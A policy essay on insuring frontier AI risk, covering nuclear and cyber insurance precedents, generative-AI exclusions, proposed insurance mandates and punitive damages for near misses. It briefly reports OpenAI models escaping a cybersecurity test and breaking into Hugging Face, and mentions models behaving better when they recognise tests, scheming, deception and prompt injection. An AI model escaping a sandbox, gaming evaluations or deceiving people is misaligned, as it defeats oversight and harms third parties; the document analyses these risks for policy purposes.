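Trout also cites a study of American drivers who let insurers monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and those who signed up became 30% safer still. An insurer could therefore treat a driver's willingness to sign up as some evidence of safe driving. An AI developer's willingness to accept close monitoring by an insurer might similarly be evidence that it is safer. But another study that Trout cites found strong evidence that car insurance causes moral hazard.

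Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because accidents are rare and potentially catastrophic. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), owned by a group of insurance companies, covers the liability of American nuclear plants. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, its engineers visit plants to gather information for underwriting and recommend ways to reduce the chance and severity of losses. The visits are independent of inspections by the government and by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body.

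Shavell expected insurers to find a plant's safety devices easier to check than its staff's training. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) has nevertheless tried to assess how companies run their plants. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure* describes inspections that focus on a plant's programmes and management. ANI's *Engineering* also lists reviews of operating incidents and of planned changes to a facility.

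ANI converts its inspectors' findings into an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. Trout reports that this rating correlates with the government regulator's reports and with the industry body's safety index, which is usually private. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, also presents evidence that premiums are related to measures of nuclear safety. This suggests that an insurer can tell well-run plants from badly run ones, as an AI insurer would have to do with developers. It doesn't show that ANI found anything the other inspectors had missed.

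Insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger well. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government-commissioned report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

Insurers add a margin to their premiums, so their real estimate was probably less pessimistic than one in 400, but an ordinary margin could hardly explain a fiftyfold difference. A more serious doubt is that some of the insurers' accuracy may have been hindsight. The 1981 study came two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and it may have used premiums set after the accident.

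ANI has advantages that an AI insurer might lack. It has a monopoly on some of the cover that plants must carry, so an operator can't look for a more lenient inspector. Reactors also change slowly, and their operators plan major modifications well in advance, whereas an AI developer may replace its main model within months.

### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance pays for losses from data breaches, ransomware and similar attacks. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to make the market grow. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) says officials and companies hoped insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, and give discounts to customers that adopted them. They also thought insurers could update their policies every year, whereas government might take years to pass a single regulation.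 Supporters of AI insurance now give much the same reasons.

The market grew, but insurers never became good at telling secure companies from insecure ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which often missed important details. For example, a company might truthfully say that it required a second proof of identity besides a password, but have forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. An insurer that asked for a technical inspection could lose the customer to a competitor that didn't. Most insurers therefore set premiums mainly by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security could expect little reduction in its premium.

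Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers often didn't know which defences to require. Even their own claims records didn't always show which defences a company had when an attacker got in. A spike in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Cyber insurers also sell advice and security tools with their policies. In *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, Talesh studied these services through interviews, observation and industry material, and found them largely symbolic because they made customers look responsible without making their data safer. Talesh also found that government regulators and rating agencies came to defer to insurers' practices without evidence that those practices worked. Something similar could happen with AI if officials treated a developer's insurance as proof that someone had checked its models properly.

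Trout replies that cyber insurance has been profitable, which suggests that insurers price the total risk fairly well. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums. Trout blames the bad results of 2020 and 2021 on a wave of attacks during the COVID-19 pandemic. But Schwarcz and Wolff say ransomware claims began rising in 2019, so the pandemic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Trout also acknowledges that exclusions and low limits protected insurers from the worst losses.

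Schwarcz and Wolff can accept that the business is profitable, because an insurer can make money without knowing which of its customers are secure. Suppose it sells $1 million of cover to each of 100 companies. Ninety have a 1% chance of a full loss and ten have an 11% chance, so the insurer expects $2 million of claims. If it charges every company $40,000, it collects $4 million and expects to pay out half. Outsiders couldn't tell from the premiums which ten companies were riskier.

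A rival that could identify the 90 safe companies could charge them $20,000 each and still pay out only half its premiums in claims. But the companies would save money only if each inspection cost less than $20,000, and a thorough inspection of a large computer network can easily cost more. By contrast, an insurer collecting a $40 million premium could afford to send a team of specialists for months. There are also too few frontier developers for an insurer to rely on averages. For both reasons, the cyber insurance record may be too pessimistic a guide to AI insurance.

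Trout also points to recent improvements. Cyber insurers now continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses, sometimes with help from the cloud companies that host them, and have agreed on some defences that every customer should have. This shows that insurers can observe more than they once learned from questionnaires, although they took many years to do so.

### Risks that insurers did and didn't foresee

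Weil argues that insurers don't need a long record of losses before they cover a new technology. They covered satellite launches before they had a history of satellite losses, and commercial nuclear plants before any had melted down. In Weil's view, an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to provide cover. But an insurer can set such a price without accurately estimating the risk, by charging a lot and limiting its cover.

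Trout's review of past catastrophes shows that insurers had prepared for some and not for others. Life insurers had planned for epidemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for interrupted trade had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before 11 September 2001, American commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and the price that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid per dollar of cover then rose more than 275-fold.

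Trout concludes that insurers price a risk fairly well when they know it exists, even if they are very uncertain about its size, but badly when it hasn't occurred to them. This risks being circular, because in hindsight one could describe almost any badly priced risk as unforeseen. Insurers knew about terrorism before 2001, for example, because attacks had already caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, but they underestimated how bad it could be. Trout says that governments and markets didn't foresee these disasters either, which is a fair defence of insurers but not a reason for outsiders to trust their estimates.

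Insurers can know about the risk of hidden misalignment, since developers and researchers discuss it openly. Trout suggests exercises in which insurers work through possible disasters, to draw their attention to risks they might otherwise miss. Knowing about misalignment gives insurers a reason to charge for it, but they still have little idea how much to charge, because they lack data comparable to the records of past epidemics that life insurers put into their models.

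### What could an underwriter observe at an AI developer?

Weil would base premiums on things an insurer can observe before any loss, such as the amount of computing used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer deploys the model. With enough access, an underwriter could also find out who can copy the model and what its agents can do without a person's approval. It could check that a test environment is cut off from the internet, a check that might have prevented the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. It could also plant examples of known misbehaviour in the developer's records and count how many the monitoring system caught.

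Trout argues that AI is in one way easier to assess than nuclear power was. Testers can cheaply red-team a working AI model, meaning they attack it to see how it fails, but they can't do this to a nuclear plant. Red-teaming can reveal a lot about whether users can get around a model's safeguards, but less about misalignment, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

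Trout also expects AI insurers to have less trouble than cyber insurers with intelligent opponents who adapt to their defences, "at least where AI systems aren't scheming against their creators". That exception matters for misalignment ratings, which largely assess whether AI systems are scheming.

An insurer would have no better tests of an AI developer's safety than an auditor has. METR had deep access to Anthropic and still wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. An insurer would probably hire METR or people with similar skills, and insurers and auditors already overlap, since one of AIUC's founders serves on METR's board. An insurer with money at stake would have a reason to pay for better tests, but it could buy only tests that someone had already invented.

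The insurer might still be more willing than an auditor to admit that it didn't know whether a developer was safe. An auditor that depends on the developer for fees may be tempted to give it the benefit of the doubt. An insurer with $500 million at stake could refuse to cover the developer, and outsiders who heard about the refusal would learn that the evidence had not convinced a company with a lot to lose. They would learn much less if the insurer was turning away every AI company.

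Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to fall back on crude measures, such as a company's size. Trout replies that even crude premiums would discourage excessive activity. A developer whose premium doubled when it ran twice as many agents, for example, would have a reason to think harder before expanding. That could reduce harm, but the developer would still save nothing on its premium by making each agent safer, and outsiders would learn little from the premium except the company's size.

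Insurers can also refuse to cover a developer that lacks certain precautions. Trout's example is protection against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads. If insurers published their requirements and properly checked compliance, a developer's insurance would show that it met them. Schwarcz and Wolff object that experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing, so insurers may require the wrong things.

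Fast-changing models make all of this harder. If a developer couldn't release a new model until its insurer had reassessed the risk, both would be under pressure to finish quickly.

Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer government to require audits, tests and reports of harm, though they admit regulators will face many of the same difficulties as insurers. Trout also supports transparency rules and sharing incident data. Mandatory reports would give insurers some of the records they lack, including records of near misses that never lead to a claim.

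For now, many insurers would rather not assess AI. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to an April report cited in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank.

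## What will insurers cover today, and what would a mandate have to require?

When a state approves an AI exclusion, the insurer may use it, but customers keep their existing cover until the clause appears in their next policy. Most companies' cover is unintended, because insurers wrote their standard policies before generative AI was common, and those policies cover many AI losses only because no clause excludes them. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI".

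*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares insurers' exposure to AI losses with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers found they were paying for hacking under policies they hadn't priced for it. They excluded those losses and began selling cyber insurance separately. They seem to be doing the same with AI, but faster.

### What general insurers are excluding

A commercial general liability policy pays when a business injures someone, damages property or commits certain wrongs, such as defamation, that insurers call "personal and advertising injury". Many American insurers build these policies from standard wording by Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO). In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which Jergler (2026) lists in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. Form CG 40 47 excludes all of these harms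 when they arise from generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 excludes only injuries and property damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

ISO's definition includes any machine-learning model that can produce content or responses, such as text and code. Suppose a builder uses a chatbot to draft a safety plan, and a visitor is hurt because the plan missed a hazard. The insurer could refuse to pay, even though the builder might have made the same mistake without the chatbot. According to CSIS, the insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed excluding "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, the builder could lose its cover if the visitor's lawyer merely alleged that a chatbot was to blame.

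*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed by April to use ISO's forms or their own versions. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. But a filing may apply to many policies or, so far, to none. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion, and a lawyer told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the forms until policies came up for renewal.

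Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write ISO's exclusions, told Jergler that without them some insurers might refuse to cover a customer at all. This is a reasonable defence if the customer can buy the excluded cover elsewhere. But *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that no "admitted" product replaced that cover, meaning none from the state-licensed insurers whose rates and policy forms regulators normally review.

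Cover for AI agents is even less certain. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no contract with OpenAI. CSIS relays advice that security chiefs should check how their companies' insurance policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does. ISO was already drafting exclusions for agents, which it confirmed eleven days before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in.

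The new exclusions barely change coverage for catastrophes, because Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Many policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single error. If one faulty model led to 50 lawsuits and the policy had a $5 million limit per error, the insurer would pay at most $5 million in total. The new exclusions therefore mainly affect the ordinary losses of businesses that use AI.

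### What specialist insurers will sell

A few insurers sell policies that name AI. Munich Re has offered its aiSure policy since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the model misses it. In an example from CSIS, Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring its performance.

This is close to what a credible certificate would require. If Munich Re has tested the tool and will pay when its error rate goes above 2%, outsiders have good reason to believe the rate is usually below 2%. The method works because both sides can count the errors. There is no agreed measure of misalignment that an insurer could write into a policy in the same way.

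Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers models that perform badly or make things up, as well as some breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer. Testudo began selling cover in January 2026 to medium-sized and large businesses that use generative AI. Its policies cover lawsuits, but only if the claim is made while the policy is in force.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, offers up to $50 million in coverage. It ties its insurance to AIUC-1, its own standard for AI agents, which includes requirements for security, data protection, reliability and accountability. To be certified, a company must pass an audit and technical tests. AIUC's customers include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. Unlike an ordinary auditor, AIUC would bear part of the cost of certifying an unsafe agent if it also carried some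 of the insurance risk. But at most $50 million is at stake, and the standard addresses how a business's agents behave in use, a much narrower question than whether a frontier model could cause a catastrophe.

Larger insurers have made more modest changes. Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern their use of AI before offering cover, and CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. AXA XL sells an add-on to its cyber policy that covers poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act. Only companies that develop or deploy their own generative models can buy it, not those that just use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that a company with its own model can show an underwriter the training data and test results, which a company renting someone else's model often can't do.

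Frontier developers should therefore be easier to assess than their customers, since they can give insurers the most evidence. But most of these products are for businesses that use AI or build on it, and their coverage limits are all far below what a frontier developer might owe.

### How much cover do the developers have?

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person who knew the policy told the paper that the figure was much lower. The paper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from the multibillion-dollar lawsuits OpenAI faced. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged the policy, said that insurers in general "don't yet have enough capacity" for model providers.

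Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books cost $1.5 billion, five times the higher figure for OpenAI's insurance cover. According to Semafor, Anthropic would pay some of that from its own funds.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its initial public offering, on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the company warns investors that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities and the rising cost of insuring directors and officers against lawsuits, and that insurance did not fully pay for the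 copyright settlement.

The warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is, because investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk, while listing an unnecessary one does the company little harm. The warning is also consistent with the "low" rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report*, because a loss can be both unlikely and too large to insure. But it suggests that no insurer has risked much money on that rating being right.

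An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. CSIS says Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google indemnify customers against intellectual property claims but cap most of their other liability to customers. OpenAI's standard terms set the cap at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If the uncapped promises in Anthropic's prospectus also concern intellectual property, they are no better evidence about liability for a catastrophe than Microsoft's copyright promise.

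Developers can also insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company they own. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered this, and Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. Suppose a developer pays its captive $100 million a year for $1 billion of cover. Both the premium and any loss stay within the corporate group. Outsiders learn nothing from the price because no independent company agreed to it.

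Frontier developers have kept releasing models with very little insurance cover. CSIS argues that many businesses are effectively prohibited from activities they can't insure, but that evidently isn't true of these developers.

### Does insurers' reluctance show that AI is dangerous?

Insurers might refuse AI risks because they think the technology is dangerous, but they would also refuse them if they simply couldn't tell. CSIS reports an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that used nine standard criteria for whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI failed three outright, raised concerns on five and passed one. One of the failures was information asymmetry, meaning that customers know much more about their AI than insurers can find out. Another was the maximum possible loss. (CSIS is inconsistent about the third, which it gives as loss frequency in one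 place and average loss in another.)

Insurers can learn little from past losses. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over a chatbot's false statement, while the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used AI to imitate its executives. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the Lloyd's market and found that most answers rested on opinion rather than data. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in June 2026 that underwriters couldn't properly evaluate frontier models, partly because developers had restricted access to the most capable ones. EconoFact notes that cyber insurers had similar trouble.

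Even an insurer with perfect information might refuse to cover AI losses, because they could all happen at once. Suppose it sells $1 million of cover to each of 1,000 companies, and each company has a 1% chance of a full loss in a year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. Now suppose all 1,000 companies rely on the same AI model, and only a fault in that model can harm them. The insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in about 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

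An insurer with $100 million of capital could safely sell the independent policies but not the others, even though each customer is equally risky in both cases. LawAI argues more generally that volatile losses force insurers to hold more capital, which is scarce. Kalinich worries about model providers for this reason, because one mistake by a developer could produce thousands of claims.

The growth in lawsuits is better evidence of real trouble. CSIS cites figures from Testudo showing that the cumulative number of American suits involving generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. But many more people were using AI by then, and copyright suits are weak evidence of whether a model is physically dangerous.

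On balance, insurers' reluctance is strong evidence that they can't estimate the risk and that losses would be correlated, but only weak evidence that AI is dangerous. They would probably decline to sell billions of dollars of catastrophe cover whether the true risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 a year, because they can't tell the difference. The exclusions also apply to builders and mortgage lenders, so they can't help anyone tell a safe AI developer from a reckless one.

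Still, a developer that could prove its risk was very low should be able to buy insurance cheaply. None seems to have done so on a large scale. That may be because the proof isn't good enough, or because a company with more than $100 billion in cash has little reason to look for insurance.

### Trout's two mandates

If developers won't buy catastrophe cover and insurers won't sell it, a law that simply required "AI insurance" might achieve little. Trout compares a mandate that would probably fail with one that might work.

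| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have cover | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few frontier developers |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Harms | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophes that the law names |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers may not exclude the named catastrophes |
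| Captives | Allowed | Pure captives not allowed |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum rating | A high rating, such as an A from the agency AM Best |

Trout expects insurers to meet the demand under the broad mandate, with several specialists in unusual risks competing for the business. Their uncertainty about the risk would push prices up, while competition would push them down. Without a minimum financial rating, financially weak insurers might undercut careful ones. Most insurers would make only a modest effort to estimate the risk beforehand and would wait to see what claims came in.

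That is a sensible way to learn about chatbots' mistakes, but insurers can't wait for a few catastrophes to happen before learning about them. They would almost certainly exclude catastrophes if the law let them. If it didn't, a limit of $100 million would give them little reason to study the worst cases. One insider told Trout that, at worst, the job would land on "someone's already crowded desk". The richest developers would satisfy the law through their captives. All of them could say they had insurance, and some people might wrongly take this as evidence of safety.

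The narrow mandate would require cover for the harms that ordinary policies leave out. Trout's examples are the failure of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the systemic risks of very widely used AI agents. An insurer with $2 billion at stake on a single developer could not wait for data on such disasters, so it would have to work out how they might happen and what would prevent them.

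Barring captives matters most for overconfident developers, because a captive's managers work for the company they insure and would probably accept its estimate of the risk. But a captive can pass part of the risk to an outside reinsurer, which then has its own money at stake. Lawmakers could perhaps let a developer count only the reinsured part of a captive's cover towards the requirement.

### Who would provide $2 billion of cover?

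Trout thinks a few insurers might offer a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at the annual price insurers had mentioned, 6–10% of the limit. For $300 million of cover, that would be $18–30 million a year. Trout expects cover to be unavailable much above $500 million, so a $2 billion mandate would require more than developers could buy.

Price is a smaller problem, at least for the richest companies. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year. For Anthropic, $200 million would be about 0.3% of a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. The larger problem is that no insurer is willing to hold so much of one unfamiliar risk.

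Trout's preferred solution is for developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. American nuclear operators set up one called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Premiums should be lower, because a mutual returns its surplus to its members. Developers could also lend it engineers with expertise that ordinary insurers lack.

If the developers couldn't agree, the government could threaten to create a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers must share the risk. Trout intends this threat to push developers toward the mutual, since the pool would charge them more. The pool would probably also do less to prevent losses, although Trout still considers it an excellent second choice. Either the mutual or the pool would almost certainly have the monopoly that Trout prefers.

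If five developers own equal shares of a mutual and one of them causes a $2 billion loss, the other four pay $1.6 billion of it. They therefore have a reason to check whether their rival is careful, and they are among the few organisations that could judge. This is a big improvement on a captive, where the developer that caused the loss bears all of it.

For a rich developer, that inspection would be the main benefit. A $2 billion policy would add little to what the company could already pay, but to get one, the company might have to convince more outsiders that its model was safe.

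Trout adds that a mandate works better if the law makes liability strict and channels it to the developer alone, as the United States in effect did with nuclear operators. If a power failure could lead to suits against the developer, the cloud company and the business running the agent, each company's insurer would have to set aside capital for the same accident. With one liable party, all of that capital could support one larger policy. But the other two companies would have less reason to be careful.

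Trout would also require the insurer to search regularly for new threats, because insurers have done worst with risks that hadn't occurred to them. Even with these conditions, outsiders might learn little if the insurer kept its findings private. To make self-certification more credible, the mandate would probably need something like Weil's rule that insurers publish their risk assessments.

### Objections to the narrow mandate

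#### Smaller developers

A start-up with $100 million in revenue, roughly what Cohere had in mid-2025, could not pay $120–200 million for insurance. Trout's mandate would spare most start-ups because it applies only at the frontier, and the required cover could grow with a developer's activity. But a company's size is a poor guide to what its models can do. If the law covered only the few most advanced developers at any time, a model could fall outside the mandate once better ones appeared, even if it could still help someone attack a power grid just as effectively. Basing the duty to insure on what a model can do would be safer, though it would cover some of the small companies that Trout wants to spare.

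Allowing captives would not help small developers either. The largest companies would insure themselves, and nobody would have much reason to create a mutual or a pool. Small developers subject to the mandate would then have to find cover in a market that hardly exists.

#### Open-weight models

Once a developer lets anyone download a model, it can't withdraw the model or see how people use it. The insurer can inspect the model before release, but afterwards it can't insist on a new safeguard or end the risk by cancelling the policy. The usual one-year policy is poorly suited to this continuing risk, especially if it covers only claims made during that year.

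A mandate could require the developer to buy many years of cover at release. If an open model has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss that uses up a $2 billion policy, the chance of such a loss within ten years is about 9.6%. The expected payout is therefore about $190 million, and the premium would be higher. For a model that the developer gives away, this might amount to a ban. Supporters of open models would object that many of their benefits go to people who pay the developer nothing, but Weil's reply about subsidies applies here too.

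#### Foreign firms

A national mandate would put domestic developers at a disadvantage if foreign developers could sell the same services without insurance. Lawmakers could apply the mandate to everyone who sells in the country, much as nearly all major oil ports require tankers to have liability insurance. CSIS describes how American and European sanctions cut off most tankers carrying Iranian oil from that insurance in 2012. The tankers couldn't unload, and Iran's exports plummeted.

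Cloud companies and large corporate customers could enforce the requirement as ports do, by refusing to host or buy uninsured models. This would work for models that people reach through a company's servers, but it would do little about a foreign model that people download and run on their own computers. Governments could also push premiums too low. China issued guidelines in March 2026 that treat insurance as a way to speed up priority technologies, including AI, and a state-backed insurer might charge too little even with an excellent financial rating.

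#### A regulator run by the industry

Frontier developers would own the mutual, so they would in effect write many of their own safety rules. Members would want one another to be careful, but they would also want low premiums and lenient inspections. The largest members could favour requirements that newcomers can't meet. Members might also withhold information from one another, since they compete far more directly than nuclear operators, which mostly served separate regions.

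A mutual would also weaken one of the best arguments for compulsory insurance, that it makes an overconfident developer pay according to someone else's estimate of the risk. Suppose the true chance of failure is 10%, and five developers' estimates range from 4% to 16% and average 10%. A mutual that used the average would charge the most optimistic developer the right price. But if the whole industry underestimated the risk by half, the average would be 5% and every member would pay too little. If insurance companies owned the pool instead, they would be less likely to share the developers' optimism, but they would know less about AI.

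Trout answers that requiring the insurer to hold a high rating would help it resist pressure to charge too little, and that the threat of government action can keep private regulators honest. Both would help, but rating agencies and officials would need to understand the risk well enough to notice when the price is too low. Trout also accepts that private regulation might crowd out public regulation and stop government from developing its own expertise. Nuclear operators' insurers work alongside a strong public regulator, so their record is not evidence that a mutual could regulate without one.

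Another worry is that a compulsory insurer would lobby to limit its customers' liability. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby too, that courts tend to award more against insured defendants, and that a study of the American tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little influence from insurers. These points are only partly reassuring, because an AI mutual would have both an insurer's interest in limiting liability and the political resources of some of the world's richest companies.

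### The CSIS alternative

CSIS would try to make AI easier to insure before anyone considered making insurance compulsory. It has four recommendations:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should build a database of AI incidents, modelled on the one that collects safety reports in aviation.
- The association of state insurance commissioners should convene federal and state officials before insurers copy the present exclusions into another generation of policies.
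- Congress should prepare a federal backstop for correlated losses that are too large for private insurers.
- Governments should license independent verification organizations and speed up work on the standards they would use.

CSIS considers the database the cheapest step and the one the others depend on. It would be most useful for frequent events, such as agents exceeding their permissions, which insurers might learn to price in the usual way. It would be less useful for catastrophes, although reports of near misses could show how one might begin.

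Weil objects to verification organizations because developers would choose and pay them. That objection is weaker if an insurer relies on a verifier's certificate and loses money when the certificate is wrong. After a bad loss, the insurer would presumably stop accepting that verifier's certificates, so a lenient verifier's certificates would become less valuable to developers.

CSIS and Trout mostly address different problems. CSIS worries that businesses will be slow to adopt AI if they can't insure it, while Trout worries that frontier developers take too little care to prevent catastrophes. The four CSIS proposals could give outsiders better evidence about AI systems and would be much easier to introduce than a $2 billion mandate. But none of them would require a frontier developer to carry insurance, so a developer could publish a "low" rating without anyone risking more money than they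 do today.

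## What can be done about catastrophes that cannot be insured?

Even a $2 billion mandate would leave the largest possible AI losses uninsured. The biggest single liability policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear plants, have limits in the low billions of dollars. Trout puts the ceiling on commercial cover at $20 billion, assuming that a company holds several such policies. American property and casualty insurers, which cover homes, cars, businesses and legal liability, had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and thinks an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more.

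The surplus is what insurers have left after setting aside money for expected claims. They couldn't spend all of it on one disaster, because it also backs their other policies, whose limits total $30–45 trillion by Trout's rough estimate. Insurers can promise that much because fires, crashes and lawsuits don't all happen at once. But if an AI system disabled much of the power grid, thousands of businesses might claim on the same day.

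Nobody could collect damages after the worst catastrophes. In a commentary for LawAI, Weil calls a harm practically noncompensable if paying for it would bankrupt the company responsible, or if it was so disruptive that the courts stopped working. Human extinction is the extreme case. The threshold may be lower than it sounds. Weil's interviewer on AXRP calculated that a $10 billion policy would pay for about 1,000 deaths, based on the value of around $10 million that American regulators place on a life. By the same measure, the insurers' entire surplus would pay for about 110,000.

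Some proposals would charge developers for the risk before a catastrophe happens. Others would enlarge the pool of money available afterwards, but this would not help if the catastrophe left no working courts.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Under Weil's proposal, a developer would pay punitive damages for near misses, based on the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. In the clinical-trial example, the participants would receive these damages on top of their $10 million, because a system that would deceive and coerce people might have done something far more harmful.

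Weil sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. In slightly simpler notation, the punitive damages for one claimant are

*S* = *N* × (*c* ÷ *C*) × (*e* ÷ *E*)

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. *C* is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct, and *c* is this claimant's share of it.

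The court awards *N* ÷ *C* dollars in punitive damages for every dollar of compensable harm, so that the developer expects to pay *N* in punitive damages in total. Compensable harm averages *C*, so punitive damages average (*N* ÷ *C*) × *C* = *N*.

The last term increases the award for claimants whose injuries are closely related to the catastrophic risk. The elasticity *e* measures how far precautions against this injury would also reduce that risk, and *E* is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, *e* is 1; if they reduce that risk by only 10%, *e* is 0.2. Damages would therefore be higher when an agent deceives people than when a chatbot makes arithmetic errors. If the average is weighted by the size of each harm, this term leaves the total unchanged.

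Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, so the expected loss, *N*, is $1 billion. Suppose also that the only smaller harm it might do is a $50 million break-in, which has a 1% chance of happening, so the expected damages from it, *C*, are $500,000. If the break-in happens, the actual damages, *c*, are 100 times *C*, so the punitive award is 100 times *N*, or $100 billion. Before releasing the model, the developer expects to pay 1% of that award, which equals *N*, as Weil intends.

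Weil suggests that a court could estimate *C* by adding up the harm the system has done. In this example, that would make *C* $50 million and the award only $1 billion. The developer's expected payment before release would fall to $10 million, a hundredth of what it should be. The shortcut works only if some near miss is almost certain. Otherwise the court must also estimate how likely the near miss was, and rarer near misses require larger awards.

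Those awards may be impossible to collect. The table shows the same model for a developer with $212 billion, roughly what Anthropic might have had after its share offering.

| Chance of a near miss | Punitive award needed | What the developer can pay | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $212 billion | $0.2 billion |
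| None | None | Nothing | Nothing |

The risk of catastrophe is the same in every row. As long as the developer can pay, making near misses rarer does not reduce the punitive damages it should expect to pay, because the award for each one rises to match. But once the award exceeds the developer's assets, the developer gains by preventing near misses even if the risk of catastrophe stays the same. For example, it might train away a model's small, visible misbehaviour without finding the cause. Weil's formula also fails if the developer eliminates compensable harm entirely, since no claimant could then receive an award.

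The Constitution is a more immediate obstacle. In the example, the punitive award is 2,000 times the actual loss. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional, which suggests a limit of around $450 million here. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case, a group that includes most of those a catastrophe would hurt.

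Weil has some precedent. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, whereas *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) argues that punitive damages should be available without malice or recklessness. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) objects that this would require a major change across all of tort law and might still violate the Constitution. Weil would also send part of the money to an AI safety fund, which would avoid giving an enormous windfall to the victims of a fairly small accident but wouldn't bring the award within the limit.

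Even without that limit, someone would have to estimate *N*. Weil suggests that evaluators could estimate, for each route to catastrophe, the chance that the model was capable of taking it and the chance that a capable model would do so. Adding the results across routes gives a minimum, because the evaluators may have missed some. The court would use the estimate that a reasonable developer should have made when it trained or released the model.

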